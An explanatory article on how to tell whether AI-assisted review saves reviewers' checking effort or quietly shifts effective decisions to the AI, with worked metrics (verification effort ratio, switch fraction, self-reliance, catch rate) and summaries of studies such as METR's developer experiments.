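# Does AI assistance reduce the work of checking, or change who decides? Measuring verification effort and decision change

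## What is the difference between saving checking effort and handing over a decision?

In AI-assisted review, a person uses an AI system to help decide cases, such as whether a court file meets the legal requirements, whether a scan shows a tumour, or whether a change to a computer program is safe to release. Usually the system makes a recommendation and the person makes the final decision. These tools often reduce the time per case, which is easy to record, but the reason for the reduction is harder to find out. The reviewer may be checking the same things faster, which saves effort. She may also have stopped checking some of them, which hands the decision to the AI because its recommendation then determines the outcome, even though she still signs it. An organisation that measures only time per case cannot tell whether reviewers are checking faster or checking less.

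Debt collection in Los Angeles offers a simple example. When a company that buys old debts sues a debtor and the debtor does not respond, the company can ask for a default judgment, a ruling in its favour without a contest. Court staff must first check whether the file meets the legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, list seven requirements for such cases and describe an AI tool that reads the file and makes a recommendation on each. Court staff keep the final decision. The researchers have so far tried the tool on law students. Research attorneys currently do the review, but the court is considering moving it to clerks, so the reviewer in this example is a clerk.

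To meet one of the seven requirements, the complaint must state the date of the debtor's last payment, a sworn declaration must contain evidence for that date, and the company must have sued within four years of it. Without the tool, the clerk works through a file of about 55 pages, finds the date in the complaint, finds the account records that support it and counts the years. With the tool, she sees the word "Satisfied", a short explanation, and quotations from the file with links to the pages.

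Suppose the requirement used to take her two minutes and now takes forty seconds (these figures are made up). She may have opened the linked pages, compared the date in the complaint with the date in the records, counted the years and ticked the box, in which case the tool replaced only her search. Or she may have read the explanation, found it plausible and ticked the box without checking the dates, in which case she would have missed any error the tool made in picking them. The time log and the form she signs would look the same in both cases.

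AI assistance can save effort without taking over the decision because finding an answer and checking one are different tasks. Worledge and colleagues suggest that it may help most where people can verify an answer faster than they could produce it, and four of their seven requirements involve searching many pages for particular facts. A good citation removes most of that searching, but some checking remains. A quotation from the complaint shows that the company claimed a certain date, but doesn't prove that the records agree. And when the tool reports that evidence is missing, there is no page to link to, so a clerk who wants to be sure has to search the file much as she did before.

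Verification effort is the time and attention a person puts into finding out whether an AI output is right. It takes the clerk who opens the pages less effort than doing the whole task unaided, and the clerk who only reads the explanation almost none.

### Verification and judgement

Reviewers can check a date against a record, but much of what they decide has no such clear answer. *Distinguishing Verification from Judgment in Human-in-the-Loop Evidence Synthesis* (Frederickson, 2026) sorts the tasks that people and AI share when they pool medical studies to inform a decision. Verification means comparing an output with a target that somebody has already set, such as checking whether the AI copied the right number from an article or whether a study meets the inclusion criterion. Judgement means choosing the target, or choosing between two kinds of error. When a study is borderline, the right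 call depends on whether missing a relevant study or including an irrelevant one would be worse for the review, given its purpose. The paper is a conceptual analysis in a conference abstract and has no data on how often people confuse the two functions, but the distinction applies fairly easily to other fields.

At the court, a clerk can verify whether a declaration is signed under penalty of perjury, but how strictly to read the rules on hearsay, which restrict second-hand evidence, is a matter of judgement that checking cannot settle. Worledge and colleagues report that several Los Angeles judges are considering a stricter reading even though it would make manual review more costly. If a tool's instructions contain the looser reading, a clerk can verify every output against it and find no mistakes, but the choice between the readings will have been made elsewhere, perhaps without anybody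 noticing that there was one. Frederickson argues that an extra human reviewer does not help with such questions unless somebody has stated the decision rule and the trade-off.

So a judgement can pass to an AI tool, or to whoever configured it, while the reviewer works as hard as ever at verification.

### Formal and effective authority

Organisational economists had terms for this distinction well before today's AI tools. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. Real authority is also called "effective authority".

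In their model, a superior and a subordinate have to pick a project. Both can spend effort on learning what the possible projects are worth, and either may fail. If the superior has learned it, she takes the project she prefers, whatever the subordinate proposes. If she has not, she could still reverse him, but it is sensible for her to approve his proposal. He knows more than she does, their interests partly overlap, and at least one of the other projects would do real damage, though she cannot tell which. Overload makes this rubber-stamping more common, because a superior with too many decisions has little time to learn about each one, and she ends up approving many projects that were not the best for her. Urgency has a similar effect.

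The clerk fits easily into the superior's role and the tool into the subordinate's. Worledge and colleagues estimate that the Los Angeles research attorneys have about four minutes per file on average, which is overload by most standards. The analogy is looser on interests, because software has no career. Its recommendations do embody priorities, though, and the vendor largely sets them in a commercial system. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, a paper on management decisions, argues that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers retain the formal sign-off. Reputation alone may be enough. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) describes an informal authority that grows as users come to believe that a system is more competent than they are, whatever the formal structure.

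A signature, then, is evidence only that the person who signed had the formal authority to decide and exercised it. To learn who had effective authority, we have to ask whether the final decision would have followed the AI's recommendation on this file if that recommendation had been wrong. If the clerk would have opened the page, seen the mistake and decided against the recommendation (an override), the authority is hers. This is true even if she agreed with the tool in every case that day, because a careful reviewer and an accurate tool will agree most of the time. It is also true if the tool changed her mind by leading her to a page that she then read and weighed for herself. If the wrong recommendation would have gone through, the authority has moved. Many real cases presumably lie in between, with a reviewer who would catch a gross error but miss a subtle one.

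Several authors have proposed what a reviewer needs to keep effective authority. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, count human approval as substantive only when the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually override or escalate. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, say reviewers also need time, incentives and mental engagement, and warn that in high-volume work a nominal reviewer may end up endorsing whatever the machine proposes. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, make the same point about the companies that build AI: "Formal human authorization may not guarantee a human decision."

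### Four arrangements of assisted review

How easily authority moves depends in part on when the person and the AI each come to the case.

A person can make an initial decision without the AI's recommendation, then see the recommendation and make a final decision. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) calls this workflow human-first. In medical imaging the usual term is second-reader use, as *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* (2024) explains: the radiologist reads the images alone and then goes over them again with the AI's analysis. This workflow makes it possible to record both decisions and compare them.

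In an AI-first workflow, the person sees the AI's recommendation from the start and accepts or rejects it. The clerk's tool works this way, so there is normally no initial decision on record to compare with the final one. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) compared two workflows in radiology, one with the AI's output available at the start of the session and one with it available only after a provisional decision. A milder variant shows the AI's marks on the image while the radiologist reads it. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, describe that variant as one in which humans keep full decisional authority. Radiologists certainly keep formal authority, but the workflow's design doesn't show whether the marks influence their reading.

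The AI can also triage cases, choosing which ones a person sees or how closely they are checked. In some of the breast-screening schemes that Sossavi and colleagues review, an examination with a very low AI score counts as normal and no radiologist looks at it. In another, a person reads every examination, and the score only determines whether a second person reads it too.

Finally, the AI can act while a person monitors. Zheng and colleagues give the example of AutoResearchClaw, a system of AI agents that may move through the stages of a research project by themselves, while a human researcher decides at set checkpoints whether the work continues. Pistillo and colleagues describe AI companies where staff look only at the agent activity that automated monitors flag. Between checkpoints or flags, the AI's action stands if the person does nothing, which is the opposite of the default in the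 clerk's office.

None of these arrangements determines who makes the decision. A radiologist who reads the scan first but defers to the AI whenever they disagree has handed over more of the decision than a clerk who sees the AI's recommendation first but still checks every page.

### Effort and authority can move separately

Four combinations are possible. "Effort" in the table means the reviewer's effort with the tool, compared with what the same work took her unaided.

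| | Effective authority stays with the person | Effective authority moves to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Effort falls | The clerk opens the linked pages, compares the dates and signs sooner. She would have caught a wrong date. | The clerk reads "Satisfied" and signs. A wrong date would have gone through. |
| Effort does not fall | The clerk reads the whole file and decides, then looks at the recommendation and changes her decision only where the file bears it out. | A manager spends as long as ever comparing three options. All three came from the AI, and a better fourth never comes up. |

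People who buy these tools mostly hope for the top left. The bottom left saves no effort, but it may still be worth having if the second look catches mistakes. The bottom right is easy to miss because a busy reviewer appears to be in charge. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workers' needs, describes a more obvious version, in which the system made the consequential decision in some jobs and the worker had to explain it to the customer. These workers may have no less to do than before, even though they no longer make the decision.

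A single case can fall into more than one cell. The clerk might open the linked pages for three requirements and accept the other four without checking. If she saves five minutes on the file, some of that is searching she no longer has to do and some is checking that nobody does any more, and the total does not show how much is each. The mix can also vary between cases. She might check large claims carefully in the morning and barely check small ones by late afternoon.

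### When handing over a decision is reasonable

It can be better to let an AI system decide, and to say so openly, when it is more accurate than the available people on some class of cases. A reviewer who overrides such a system may often replace a right answer with a wrong one. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno stress that delegation to AI has to be compared with an alternative, and an attorney with four minutes per file is easier to outperform than one with an hour.

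Aghion and Tirole treat delegating formal authority as a trade-off. The superior loses control over which projects go ahead, but the subordinate puts more work into his proposals because nobody will overrule him, and this also reduces her workload. Only the reduced workload seems to carry over to software, which doesn't depend on incentives. Delegating to software can, however, weaken the incentives of the people who use it. Espinal Maya (2026), in *From Automation to Augmentation*, summarises a model in which a firm may withhold authority from an AI that performs better than its staff, because people who no longer decide have less reason to develop their own judgement.

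Whether to hand over a decision depends on more than accuracy. Park cites a result by the economist Wouter Dessein that delegation is efficient only when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. Two court tools might make the same number of mistakes, one mostly letting through claims that are too old and the other mostly holding up valid ones. Deciding which tool is better is a judgement in Frederickson's sense, and the court would have to make it before delegating anything. The stakes also matter. Zheng and colleagues would delegate routine and reversible actions broadly and ask for stronger authorisation where mistakes are costly or hard to undo. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025) likewise says that AI may eventually act alone on narrow, low-risk tasks.

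Handing over a decision also requires someone who has the authority to delegate it and uses that authority. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026) treats correctness and authority as separate questions, so good evidence for an action does not give a system permission to take it. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), on what people want from AI agents, similarly frames the design problem as deciding what to delegate, under whose authority, and which forms of human participation to keep. A court that delegated openly would say which requirements the tool decides, assign someone to monitor its errors, and stop asking clerks to sign for those requirements. If the decisions pass to the tool without anyone acknowledging it, the clerk remains answerable for outcomes she does not control, and the court still counts her as a safeguard.

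## How is the effort of checking measured?

A log that records only the time per file doesn't show how much of that time went into checking, so measuring checking requires dividing the time by activity. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) divides the time a person spends on an AI-assisted task into four parts: specifying the task, waiting for the output, checking it, and repairing any errors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) uses a similar list, but leaves out waiting and adds the work of breaking a large task into pieces that an AI agent can handle. The court clerk spends almost no time on specifying because somebody else configured her tool, while a programmer who delegates a new feature to an agent may spend much of the morning on it.

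Checking is harder to separate from other work in a recording than in theory. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) labelled videos of software developers' screens in steps of about ten seconds. In the 44 usable recordings of tasks where developers could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and about 4% waiting for it. The 9% could overstate or understate the time spent checking. It includes cleanup, which is repair, but excludes testing and debugging, which had their own label, even though running a test is one of the main ways to find out whether AI-written code works.

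The amount of checking depends heavily on how people use the tool. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded the screens and keystrokes of 48 workers on 16 tasks, such as analysing data or designing a web page. Work was 24.3% faster when people used AI for single steps of an existing routine, but 17.7% slower when they handed it whole tasks, largely because of time spent on verification and debugging. The workers chose their own tools, so some of the difference may be due to which workers chose which tools.

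### The verification effort ratio

The verification effort ratio helps compare workflows. It is the human checking time per case with AI, divided by the human time for the whole case without AI. There seems to be no standard definition, so anyone who reports such a ratio has to state what the numerator and denominator include.

Suppose a case takes a reviewer ten minutes unaided. With the AI tool she needs one minute to set it up, three to check the output and one to repair it. Meanwhile the time from the case's arrival to its decision falls from five days to one, because cases no longer queue for a free reviewer. These invented figures support at least five different summaries:

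| Summary | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verification effort ratio | 3 ÷ 10 minutes | 0.3 |
| The same with repair in the numerator | 4 ÷ 10 minutes | 0.4 |
| Checking as a share of assisted human time | 3 ÷ 5 minutes | 60% |
| Fall in total human time | from 10 to 5 minutes | 50% |
| Fall in elapsed time | from 5 days to 1 | 80% |

A vendor could advertise an 80% saving and a critic could reply that staff now spend most of their time checking a machine, and both would be telling the truth. The 9% from the screen recordings is a share of assisted time, so it is comparable to the 60% here but not to the 0.3.

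Elapsed time matters to the person waiting for the decision, but it is a poor measure of checking effort. Most of the five days was spent in a queue. An office could shorten that wait by hiring a second reviewer, without using AI or changing how closely anyone reads. Both parts of the ratio should therefore use active time, the minutes a person spends working on the case.

Even when the minutes are recorded accurately, a fall in the ratio from 0.3 to 0.1 is as ambiguous as a fall in time per case. Either could mean that the checks became quicker or that the reviewer stopped doing some of them.

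### Timing people at work: METR's developer study

Becker and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran the best-known study to time assisted work under realistic conditions. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced developers worked through 246 tasks from open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. For each task, a simulated coin flip determined whether the developer could use AI, which mostly meant the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

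The developers logged their own hours, and the logs were fairly reliable. On the tasks with recordings, the slowdown was 24% by their logs and 25% by the length of the videos. The developers could therefore report how long a task had taken, but they misjudged how that compared with doing the same work without AI. Reviewers have to make the same comparison when a survey asks how much time a tool saves them.

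The 19% figure is now out of date. It describes early-2025 tools used by developers who knew their code unusually well, and METR has since tried to update it. In August 2025, METR began a similar experiment with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), while the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

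METR calls these results unreliable. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. The experiment therefore probably lacks many of the tasks where AI helps most. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more.

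The same problem affects the verification effort ratio, because its denominator is the time people take without the tool. Once people no longer want to work without it, an organisation loses the chance to measure that time. Timing a sample of unaided cases before introducing the tool would help.

Active time has also become harder to record. Developers in the later experiment often worked on something unrelated while an agent ran, and some had trouble saying how long the original task had taken. If a developer answers email for twenty minutes while an agent runs, those minutes are elapsed time, not active time. But if she occasionally glances at the agent's progress, she spends part of that time checking, and few people would log that part accurately. METR regards its time measurements as unreliable for developers who run several agents at once.

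### Which average?

Even perfect time records can be averaged in more than one way. Suppose a tool lengthens a short case from 10 minutes to 15 and shortens a long one from 100 minutes to 60. Total time falls from 110 minutes to 75, so the ratio of the mean times is 0.68, a saving of 32%. The ratios for the two cases are 1.5 and 0.6. Their arithmetic mean is 1.05, which makes the tool look 5% slower. Their geometric mean, the square root of 1.5 × 0.6, is 0.95, which makes it look 5% faster.

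The ratio of mean times, the mean of the ratios and the geometric mean of the ratios are each correct for a different question. The ratio of mean times weights every minute equally, so longer cases have more influence. The mean of the ratios weights every case equally, but it gives increases more weight than equivalent decreases. If one case takes twice as long and another half as long, the ratios are 2 and 0.5, and their mean is 1.25. The geometric mean also weights every case equally, but a doubling and a halving cancel out.

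Lijo recommends the ratio of mean times because it corresponds to what a manager means by hours saved. The mean of ratios is also harder to measure because it requires both an assisted and an unaided time for each case. In most experiments people do each case only once, so researchers can put limits on the mean of ratios but cannot estimate it. Researchers can likewise calculate the verification effort ratio from total minutes or average it over cases, and total minutes are the safer default for the same reasons.

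In METR's data, the choice of mean affects the estimated slowdown. Becker and colleagues fitted a regression to the logarithm of the time each task took, adjusting for the developer's forecast of that time. This estimates the ratio of geometric means. Lijo reran the regression on the public data and got the same slowdown, 18.8%. Using the same 246 tasks and the same adjustment, he then estimated the ratio of arithmetic means and got 24.0%.

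The difference comes mainly from the spread of the times. Tasks with AI varied more in length, and a few very long ones pull up an ordinary mean more than a geometric one. If the logarithms of the times follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the ordinary mean equals the geometric mean multiplied by e^(σ²/2). It follows that

ratio of mean times = geometric mean ratio × e^((σ₁² − σ₀²)/2),

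where σ₁ is the spread with AI and σ₀ the spread without it. Lijo puts these at 0.66 and 0.60 after the adjustment. The correction factor is then about 1.04, which turns 1.19 into 1.23 and accounts for most of the gap.

Dividing the raw mean times without adjustment gives a third figure, a 34% slowdown. This overstates the slowdown because the tasks on which developers could use AI were, by chance, somewhat longer to begin with, with an average forecast of 116 minutes against 106 for the other tasks. Becker and colleagues reported the raw figure and explained why they preferred the adjusted one.

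None of these differences is large compared with the statistical uncertainty. METR's 95% interval for the 19% slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. Lijo uses a method meant for small numbers of participants and gets an interval that just includes no effect. An average also cannot show how often the tool helped. Nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so the data are compatible with AI having saved time on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

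### The ceiling on any speed-up

Checking time also limits how much faster the work can get, however good the AI is. If a case takes H minutes unaided, and the person spends P minutes specifying, L waiting and V checking, then the work can be at most H ÷ (P + L + V) times faster, since repairs only add to the total. Lijo and Liang both compare this to Amdahl's law in computing, where the part of a job that cannot run faster limits the speed of the whole. In the ten-minute example, an AI that never made a mistake would save the minute of repair and leave four minutes of work, making the work 2.5 times faster. If specifying and waiting took no time either, the limit would be 10 ÷ 3, or about 3.3, which is one divided by the verification effort ratio.

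*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI benchmark built from the work of professionals in 44 occupations. Experts reported that the tasks in its public set of 220 took them 404 minutes on average. GPT-5 produced a draft in roughly four and a half minutes, about 90 times faster, but an expert needed 109 minutes to assess a draft, which gives a verification effort ratio of 109 ÷ 404, or 0.27. Lijo calculates that if somebody reviews every draft for that long, the whole process can be at most 404 ÷ (109 + 4.5), or about 3.6 times, faster than unaided work.

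Patwardhan and colleagues estimated a much smaller speed-up. Graders preferred GPT-5's draft to a human expert's work 39% of the time. The estimate assumes that the expert reviews one draft and does the whole task herself in the other 61% of cases. She would then work 1.12 times faster than unaided, or 1.39 times faster if she kept asking for new drafts. With the older GPT-4o, whose drafts graders preferred only 12.5% of the time, trying one draft was slower than working without AI, because reviewing took more time than the few usable drafts saved.

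The assumption that every losing draft must be fully redone is pessimistic. When other experts reviewed the GPT-5 drafts that had lost, they most often judged them acceptable but weaker than the human's, and such drafts might need only light repair. Lijo therefore treats 1.12 and 3.6 as the ends of a range for a single try. The true value within that range depends on repair time, which nobody measured.

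The 109 minutes are themselves a proxy for the time checking would take. The graders were ranking unlabelled pieces of work and writing detailed justifications. Deciding whether to approve a document is a different task and could take more or less time. The calculation also omits the review that a supervisor would often give to a human's work. Including it would raise the unaided time and make AI look better. Patwardhan and colleagues also leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which would make AI look worse. About 3% of GPT-5's losing drafts were classed as catastrophic.

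GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and newer ones presumably lose fewer comparisons. This brings the actual speed-up closer to the ceiling but doesn't raise the ceiling, which depends on how long checking takes. Better links to the evidence would raise it by making checking faster, but so would skipping half the checks. If checking used to take a quarter of the time needed to do the work unaided, the speed-up could not exceed fourfold. For a firm's claim of a tenfold speed-up on such work to be true, the checking must have changed, and the firm should be able to explain how.

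Liang proposes that human effort grows in proportion to the size of the task for as long as a person has to specify or inspect some fixed share of it. A better AI would then reduce the effort per page, but twice as many pages would still take twice as long. This is a theoretical model with simulations and no data on people, and Liang acknowledges that the proportionality is built into its assumptions. Automatic checks, such as formal verification or a good set of tests for code, could keep verification effort from growing with the output. But a person would still have to specify whatever the AI cannot infer, so in this model the total effort on novel work keeps growing with the size of the task.

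### Measures other than time

Besides time, effort can be measured by the share of outputs that a person still has to review. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) estimated this "review burden" for six kinds of document work in regulated finance, such as extracting terms from fund documents and reconciling account statements. Ahuja ran these tasks on four AI models in three configurations. The plain version only did the task. The "governed" version also had to cite its source for each answer, state its confidence and decline to answer when the document gave no support. The "verified" version added a second pass in which the model checked its output against the source.

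Ahuja calculated how much of the AI's output a reviewer would have to inspect if she started with the answers in which the AI was least confident and stopped once no more than 1% of all answers would still be wrong. The study had no human reviewers. Ahuja set the stopping point on half of the cases and applied it to the other half, as a firm would calibrate on a pilot before moving to new work. The reviewer would have to inspect 100% of the output from the plain version, 49% from the governed version and 44% from the verified version.

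The plain version's 100% is less informative than it looks, because that version stated no confidence, so the rule had nothing to sort by and sent everything to review. A real reviewer might have chosen what to check by something else, such as the size of the sums involved. The reductions for the other two versions are more informative, but errors exceeded the 1% limit in 3 of 20 tests with the governed version and 4 of 20 with the verified one. The verified version's second pass also made the tool take 2.3 times as long as the plain version. The stated confidence was a fairly weak guide to which answers were wrong, and for summaries of real filings it was hardly better than chance.

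Ahuja warns that choosing the stopping point with hindsight, after seeing where the errors were, understates the burden about 2.7-fold. That figure applies only to the plain version, where the burden is 37.5% with hindsight and 100% with the realistic method. For the governed version, the understatement is about 1.2-fold (40% against 49%). For the verified version, hindsight gives a slightly higher burden than the realistic method (47% against 44%), presumably because stopping at the realistic point missed too many errors in some tests. The general warning is still sound, since no reviewer knows in advance where the errors are.

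A share of outputs also doesn't measure the amount of work. If a reviewer skips half the answers, her checking time falls by half only if the remaining ones are no harder than average, and the answers an AI is least sure of may well be the hard ones. The share also doesn't measure how well she checks the answers she looks at. Ahuja's calculation in effect assumes that she corrects every error she is shown, but real reviewers don't correct them all.

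Effort can also be measured by counting the pieces of evidence a reviewer opens. The court's tool could log whether the clerk follows each link to the file. Lijo used a similar count in an experiment where the reviewer was an AI model. It checked short financial briefs containing nine figures, some of which had a seeded error, and it could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. The model caught none of the seeded errors when allowed no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three, and all of them with nine, which was enough to cover every line.

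Recording what a reviewer opens is more specific than timing the review, because it shows which facts the reviewer could have compared. In another part of the experiment, the AI reviewer corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews in which it had opened a line that exposed the error. People are less predictable, since a clerk can open a page without taking in the date, and an experienced clerk may know from the first page of the file that something is wrong. Counting opened pages also gives staff a reason to open pages without reading them, if they know about the count.

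Edits and rejections are also easy to count, and they are evidence that a person engaged with the output. The developers in METR's 2025 study accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. All of them said they had to modify AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. But editing is repair rather than checking, and reviewers also edit for reasons other than error. Some of the developers' changes, for example, concerned style and coding conventions. Unedited output is even harder to interpret, because the reviewer may have checked a correct answer thoroughly or never read it.

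Researchers can also ask people how hard they worked. Three quarters of the developers reported that they read every line of AI-generated code, which a count of edits could neither confirm nor refute. Some found that working with AI took less effort, even though it took more time on average, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. Becker and colleagues consider whether developers were accepting slower work because it was easier, but find the evidence mixed. One developer said that with AI he "didn't really think about some of the problems". That would count as a lower workload, but the tool might have either relieved him of tedious work or made some decisions for him.

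### Whether the checking could have changed the outcome

None of these measures shows whether the checking could have changed the outcome. Suppose four clerks each spend three minutes checking a case that used to take ten, so each has a verification effort ratio of 0.3. Only the first clerk's check could have prevented a wrong judgment. That clerk compares the dates in the complaint and the account records, and would have stopped the case if they differed. The second reads the AI's explanation twice. The third opens every page the tool cites, but the record that contradicts it is on a page it did not cite. The fourth finds mistakes reliably, but reports them only after the judgment has gone out.

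Low effort does not necessarily mean that the checker has little control over the decision. A specialist who sees at a glance that a date is impossible can reject it after almost no time and without opening any sources.

Rejections and edits are the closest thing to evidence of control, since they show a person changing what the AI produced. But a reviewer who rejects good answers will have more of them than a careful reviewer with an accurate tool. An organisation can tell the two apart only if it knows what each would have decided without the AI and what each did when the AI was wrong.

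## How are changed decisions counted?

Experiments on assisted decisions usually follow the human-first workflow, so they record an initial and a final decision for each case. Researchers compare both decisions with the AI's recommendation and, if they know it, the correct answer. The common measures differ in which of these four items they use.

The agreement fraction needs only the final decision and the recommendation:

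agreement fraction = final decisions that match the AI's recommendation ÷ all final decisions

Any office that stores both the AI's recommendations and the final decisions can calculate how often they agree. But as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, this rate doesn't distinguish people who relied on the AI from people whose own judgement happened to agree with it.

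The switch fraction deals with this by leaving out the cases where the two agreed from the start:

switch fraction = decisions switched to the AI's answer ÷ decisions that initially differed from the AI's answer

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) gives both formulas and applies them to an experiment in which 249 people answered multiple-choice logic questions, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right on four of every six questions. The switch fraction measures how often people who initially disagreed with the AI changed to its answer, but not whether they were right to change.

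### Separating good switches from bad ones

To judge the switches, researchers also need the correct answer. When exactly one of the two was right at the start, there are four possible outcomes:

| Initial decision | AI's recommendation | Final decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct switch |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Missed correction |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct refusal |
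| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Harmful switch |

Two rates follow from these outcomes. He and colleagues took them from work that Schemmer and colleagues published in 2023:

relative AI reliance = correct switches ÷ (correct switches + missed corrections)

relative self-reliance = correct refusals ÷ (correct refusals + harmful switches)

Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person switched to the AI's answer, out of the cases where the person was initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which a person kept their answer, out of the cases where they were initially right and the AI disagreed. Neither measure means much alone, because someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse.

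Relative self-reliance comes closest to the test of effective authority, which is whether a wrong recommendation would have gone through. But it covers only cases the reviewer would have got right without help, and these can be few.

### An example with two groups of reviewers

Suppose two groups of reviewers each decide the same 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and the groups are equally good without the AI. These invented figures show how the initial decisions compare with the AI's recommendations, and how often each group then switches:

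| Initial decision | AI's recommendation | Cases | Group A switches | Group B switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 730 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 70 | 50 | 10 |
| Wrong | Right | 170 | 150 | 150 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Unaided, the reviewers are right in 730 + 70 = 800 cases, or 80%. The AI is right in 730 + 170 = 900 cases, so the AI-alone baseline is 90%. The example assumes that no reviewer changes an answer that the AI agrees with.

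| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 960 ÷ 1,000 = 96% | 920 ÷ 1,000 = 92% |
| Switch fraction | 200 ÷ 240 = 83% | 160 ÷ 240 = 67% |
| Relative AI reliance | 150 ÷ 170 = 88% | 150 ÷ 170 = 88% |
| Relative self-reliance | 20 ÷ 70 = 29% | 60 ÷ 70 = 86% |
| Accuracy | 900 ÷ 1,000 = 90% | 940 ÷ 1,000 = 94% |
| Catch rate | 20 in 100 | 60 in 100 |

Group A's reviewers override the AI 40 times, correcting an error in 20 cases and rejecting a right answer in the other 20, so their accuracy is the same as the AI's alone. An organisation could get the same accuracy without reviewers by accepting every recommendation. Group B's reviewers override the AI 80 times, correcting 60 errors and rejecting 20 right answers, so they make 40 more right decisions than the AI alone.

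Group A's accuracy rises from 80% to 90% when it starts using the tool, and all of that gain comes from the AI. A before-and-after comparison would not show the source of the gain, so a manager could easily conclude that people and AI work well together.

The agreement fractions barely differ because the reviewers and the AI agreed on 760 of the 1,000 cases before anyone saw a recommendation. Reviewers who ignored the AI would still agree with it on 76% of cases. The worse group also has the higher agreement fraction, so an organisation that treated agreement as a sign of quality would rank that group above the better one.

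The switch fraction separates these two groups better, but it can also fail. Suppose a third group switches in 100 of the 170 cases where only the AI is right and in 60 of the 70 where only the person is right. Its 160 switches give it the same switch fraction and agreement fraction as Group B, but its accuracy is 84% and it catches only 10 of the AI's 100 errors.

Group B's self-reliance of 86% is also much higher than its catch rate of 60 in 100. The difference comes from the 30 cases that both the reviewer and the AI got wrong. Relative self-reliance leaves these out because the reviewer had no right answer to keep, but the reviewer still let those errors through. If the reviewers had shared 60 of the AI's 100 errors instead of 30, the same self-reliance would have given a catch rate of about 34 in 100. A court that wants to know how many bad judgments its clerks will miss therefore needs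 the catch rate, because relative self-reliance measures only how often people keep a right answer when the AI is wrong.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) combines the two reliance rates into one number by dividing the rate at which people follow good advice by the rate at which they follow bad advice. A result of 1 means that people follow the AI equally often whether it is right or wrong. Group A scores about 1.2 (88% ÷ 71%), so its reviewers can hardly tell good advice from bad. Group B scores about 6.2. But the ratio can be high even when someone rarely follows good advice. A reviewer who switched in only 17 of the 170 cases with good advice and one of the 70 with bad advice would score 7.0, higher than either group, with an accuracy of just 82%.

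All the measures that depend on disagreement suffer from small samples. In the example, only 7% of cases test relative self-reliance, so a reviewer who decides 100 cases sees about seven such cases. One more mistake would change her score by 14 percentage points. These cases become rarer as the AI becomes more accurate.

### More than two possible answers

In a yes-or-no case, a person and an AI that are both wrong must agree. With five options, they can both be wrong and still disagree, and researchers treat these cases differently. The two reliance rates that He and colleagues use exclude them. Bo and colleagues count a switch from one wrong option to another as over-reliance, and staying with the original wrong option as correct self-reliance. They reason that switching gains nothing and that people may learn more by working on the question themselves. Two studies could therefore calculate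 different self-reliance rates from identical answers.

For numerical answers, such as an estimate of repair costs, a person can also move part of the way towards the AI. The usual measure is the weight of advice, for which Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Logg, Minson and Moore:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − initial estimate)

If an assessor first puts the repair at $10,000, the AI suggests $14,000, and she settles on $13,000, the weight is 3,000 ÷ 4,000 = 0.75. A weight of 0 means she kept her own figure, and 1 means she adopted the AI's.

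To count how often people relied on the AI, researchers have to choose a cut-off for the weight of advice. Bo and colleagues had 400 people guess the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in photographed jars before and after seeing advice generated with GPT-4o. People relied on the advice in 79.7% of trials if any move towards it counted as reliance, 60.7% if they had to move more than halfway, and 32.7% if they had to adopt it almost completely.

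The formula also becomes unstable when the first guess is close to the advice. In the jar experiment, one person's guess went from 600 to 4,480 after advice of 544, which gives a weight of −69.3. Bo and colleagues excluded weights above 5 or below −5. They also left cases out of the reliance analysis if the first guess was near the advice, since a person who guessed 700 may see advice of 750 as agreement.

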